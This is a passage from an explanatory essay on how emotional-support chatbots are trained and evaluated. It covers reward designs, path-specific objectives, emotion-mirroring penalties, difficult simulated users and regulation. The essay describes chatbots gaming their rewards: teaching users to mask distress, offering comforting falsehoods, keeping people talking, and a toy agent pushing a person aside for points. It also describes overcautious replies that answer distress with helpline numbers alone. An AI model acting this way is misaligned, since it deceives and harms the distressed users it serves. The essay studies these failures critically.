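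The rubric's requirement that the user be eager to continue could encourage candour, since the example user wants to say more about themselves. But it could also teach a chatbot to keep people talking when they would do better to leave. A developer could drop this requirement and keep the rest of the rubric.

In a study with 68 people, 62.5% preferred the trained chatbot's empathy to the original's in everyday conversations, and 68.8% preferred it in harder ones. Participants were comparing replies to somebody else's situation, so the study can't show whether the replies helped anyone in distress or made them more candid.

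*Need-Aware Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Emotionally Intelligent LLM Agents* (Bo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) scores a simulated user's emotional relief and cognitive growth, meaning progress in understanding the problem and planning what to do. Relief gets most of the weight when the user is very agitated, and cognitive growth gets more when the user is moderately agitated and, in theory, more ready to think. The reward depends on how both scores change over the next few turns, and looking two turns ahead worked best.

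On 100 simulated users, the method averaged 79.1 across the relief and cognitive growth scores. The best earlier method, which Tencent's team used to train on emotion scores alone, averaged 66.9. Relief rose from 74.0 to 88.9 and cognitive growth from 59.8 to 69.3. With fixed equal weights, the average was 74.5, so adjusting the weights to the user's state helped in this simulation.

If one score rises while the other falls, the method switches to equal weights. This makes it harder for a gain in one score to offset a loss in the other, but doesn't prevent it, although Bo and colleagues say it does. If relief rises by 4 and understanding falls by 2, the reward is 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 2 = 1. A comforting falsehood could still be rewarded, whereas a limit on how far understanding can fall would rule it out.

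Rewarding a plan brings training closer to the causes of distress than rewarding calm does. But the reward still looks only minutes ahead, and planning to apply to the hardship fund doesn't by itself get the rent paid. As in Tencent's experiment, the reward comes from the simulated user's internal state, so training doesn't reward the chatbot for teaching users to mask distress. A developer would lose that protection by replacing the simulated scores with real users' ratings.

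### Giving no credit for changes in candour

Another approach is to keep the score but not reward a chatbot for gains that come from changing how candidly people answer. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) developed the general method in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. It rewards a system only for effects that don't pass through a "delicate" part of the world. A part is delicate if designers can't easily say what it should be like and a system could do harm by deliberately changing it. A person's political beliefs are one example.

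The paper illustrates its method with an agent rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point. The short route earns 10, but a person is standing in the way, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10 points. Under the paper's method, the agent scores every action as if the person were still on the path, so pushing them earns nothing and the agent takes the long route. If the person falls in by accident, the agent will take the short route, because the scoring leaves out only the agent's own effect on where the person is.

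For distress, the developer would have to treat candour as delicate, not distress itself, or the chatbot would get no credit for comforting anyone. Write M₀ for the amount the student would have masked with some trusted default chatbot. The method then replaces E = F − M with

adjusted score = F − M₀.

Lowering felt distress (F) still improves the score, but extra masking doesn't. In the ten-unit example, with M₀ at zero, the masking chatbot's score stays at 8.

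Calculating this score requires separate values for F and M, which nobody can observe. Farquhar and colleagues also note that experiments alone can't identify such effects over more than one step, so a developer has to simulate them or make further assumptions. A simulator that records felt distress separately makes the method unnecessary, because the developer can directly reward reductions in felt distress. With real users, the closest substitute for that record is the independent interviewer, since a chatbot has less influence over how candid people are with somebody else.

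The method removes the incentive to teach masking, but the chatbot could still teach it by accident. Farquhar's team tested a simulated system that recommended articles to users who became more interested in whatever they saw. Treating users' preferences as delicate slowed but didn't stop the drift in those preferences, with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations caused some drift. Similarly, a chatbot might give brisk lists of advice because they help most students, but those lists could still discourage a few from confiding in it.

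### A penalty for mirroring the user's emotion

Chatbots can also make distress worse by echoing it. Jiao, Murali and Afroogh (2026), in *AI Empathy Erodes Cognitive Autonomy in Younger Users*, worry that young people who always get emotional agreement won't learn to manage their feelings. They propose a penalty based on software that compares the sentiment of the user's message with that of the reply:

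reward = helpfulness − 0.1 × max(0, similarity − 0.3).

A reply with an emotional similarity of 0.8 to the user's message would lose 0.05, and one with a similarity below 0.3 would lose nothing. This could discourage a chatbot from fuelling a student's anger at their landlord. But a breezy "you'll be fine" is emotionally unlike a message full of dread, so it would probably lose nothing, while "that sounds frightening" might be penalised. The penalty therefore doesn't discourage false reassurance, and it could favour the brisk cheerfulness that makes people stop confiding.

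The proposal also includes a classifier that detects strong emotion and switches the chatbot to a "Stoic Mode" with fewer emotional words and no unconditional validation. If students notice that the chatbot responds less warmly when they sound desperate, they have a reason to send calmer messages. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that such a chatbot could respond insensitively to self-harm or trauma, and require safety rules that override it in a crisis.

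The researchers have not yet reported any experiments. They plan to have experts rate 500 pairs of replies, then to test simulated users, and finally to work with adolescents and measure whether they get better at reappraisal. In that last stage, the researchers should also ask the adolescents privately whether they held anything back from the chatbot.

### Testing with users who are hard to help

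Most simulated users explain their problem clearly and cheer up within a few turns. In *When Seekers Are Hard to Help* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), eight experienced counsellors played difficult clients based on people they had met in practice. They saw chatbots miss indirect signs of danger, offer advice after a line of sympathy, and agree with clients too readily. The researchers then built a simulated user that says little, withholds personal details, rejects suggestions and has unstable emotions.

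One study tested 17 systems on 50 cases and used another language model to score the conversations from 1 to 5. Even GPT-5.4, the best system overall, scored only 1.82 for keeping the simulated users in these cases engaged and 1.52 for improving their mood. Those scores were 63% and 69% lower than with ordinary simulated users.

The simulator probably causes some of the fall in mood. At each turn, it has a 30% chance of being required to make the user more negative, frustrated or resistant, however good the reply was. Comparing systems is more informative, since the same rule applied to all of them.

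Yang and colleagues also trained a small model on GPT-5.4's conversations. Its score for adapting to the user rose from 1.28 to 2.14 after training on conversations with ordinary users, to 2.50 after training on difficult ones, and to 2.62 after training on a mixture. Its score for improving mood rose only from 1.10 to 1.42 with the mixture.

Such tests need no private data and can stop a developer from choosing a chatbot that comforts only people who are easy to comfort. They don't yet test for masking, because the simulated users withhold information and resist help but aren't designed to pretend to feel better. A developer could add simulated users who pretend, and check whether the chatbot notices that the rent is still unpaid when the student says everything is fine.

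### A separate mode for long-term well-being

Anderson and colleagues want companies to offer at least one opt-in mode that aims at long-term well-being, without replacing ordinary training. Users could also set the chatbot to carry out their requests, think alongside them or challenge them, and could overrule it when it pushed back. Companies would disclose what each mode optimizes.

The paper compares three training signals by cost. The cheapest scores individual replies for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty. The next uses a model to predict how a conversation will turn out from part of it. The most expensive compares whole conversations by their outcomes, such as how much people regretted their decisions. The first two are proxies that a chatbot can exploit, and the third requires following up with people after the conversation.

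One objection is that following people for weeks invites surveillance. Anderson and colleagues agree that measurement must protect privacy, and propose collecting as little data as possible, only from people who opt in. They add that companies already optimize for engagement, which can affect people's lives without anyone checking how. That fairly answers the claim that doing nothing is neutral, but a company could still use "well-being" to justify collecting far more data than it needs.

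The paper reports no experiment, so it can't show that such a mode would help. People who choose to be challenged may be the least likely to mask distress, in which case results from this mode would be weak evidence about everyone else.

### What regulators ask for

Regulators ask for evidence of outcomes when a company sells software as a treatment. In the United States, such software counts as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared Rejoyn, an app for depression, in 2024 after a trial that compared it with a sham app. The European Union also requires a clinical evaluation of medical software. When the FDA's advisers met in November 2025 to discuss generative AI devices for mental health, the agency had not yet authorized any.

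No regulator appears to require similar evidence for the general-purpose chatbots that most people use for emotional support. The EU's AI Act bans manipulation that causes significant harm, but it doesn't require companies to find out whether distressed users got better.

California's companion chatbot law, signed in October 2025, requires companies to report every year, starting in July 2027, how many times they referred users to crisis services. That figure doesn't show what happened to those users. A company whose chatbot answered every sad message with helpline numbers would report a high number, even if its users learned to stop sending sad messages.

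The US Federal Trade Commission came closer to asking about outcomes in September 2025, when it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they measure and monitor harm to children and teenagers from companion chatbots. The order did not set a standard for the companies to meet.
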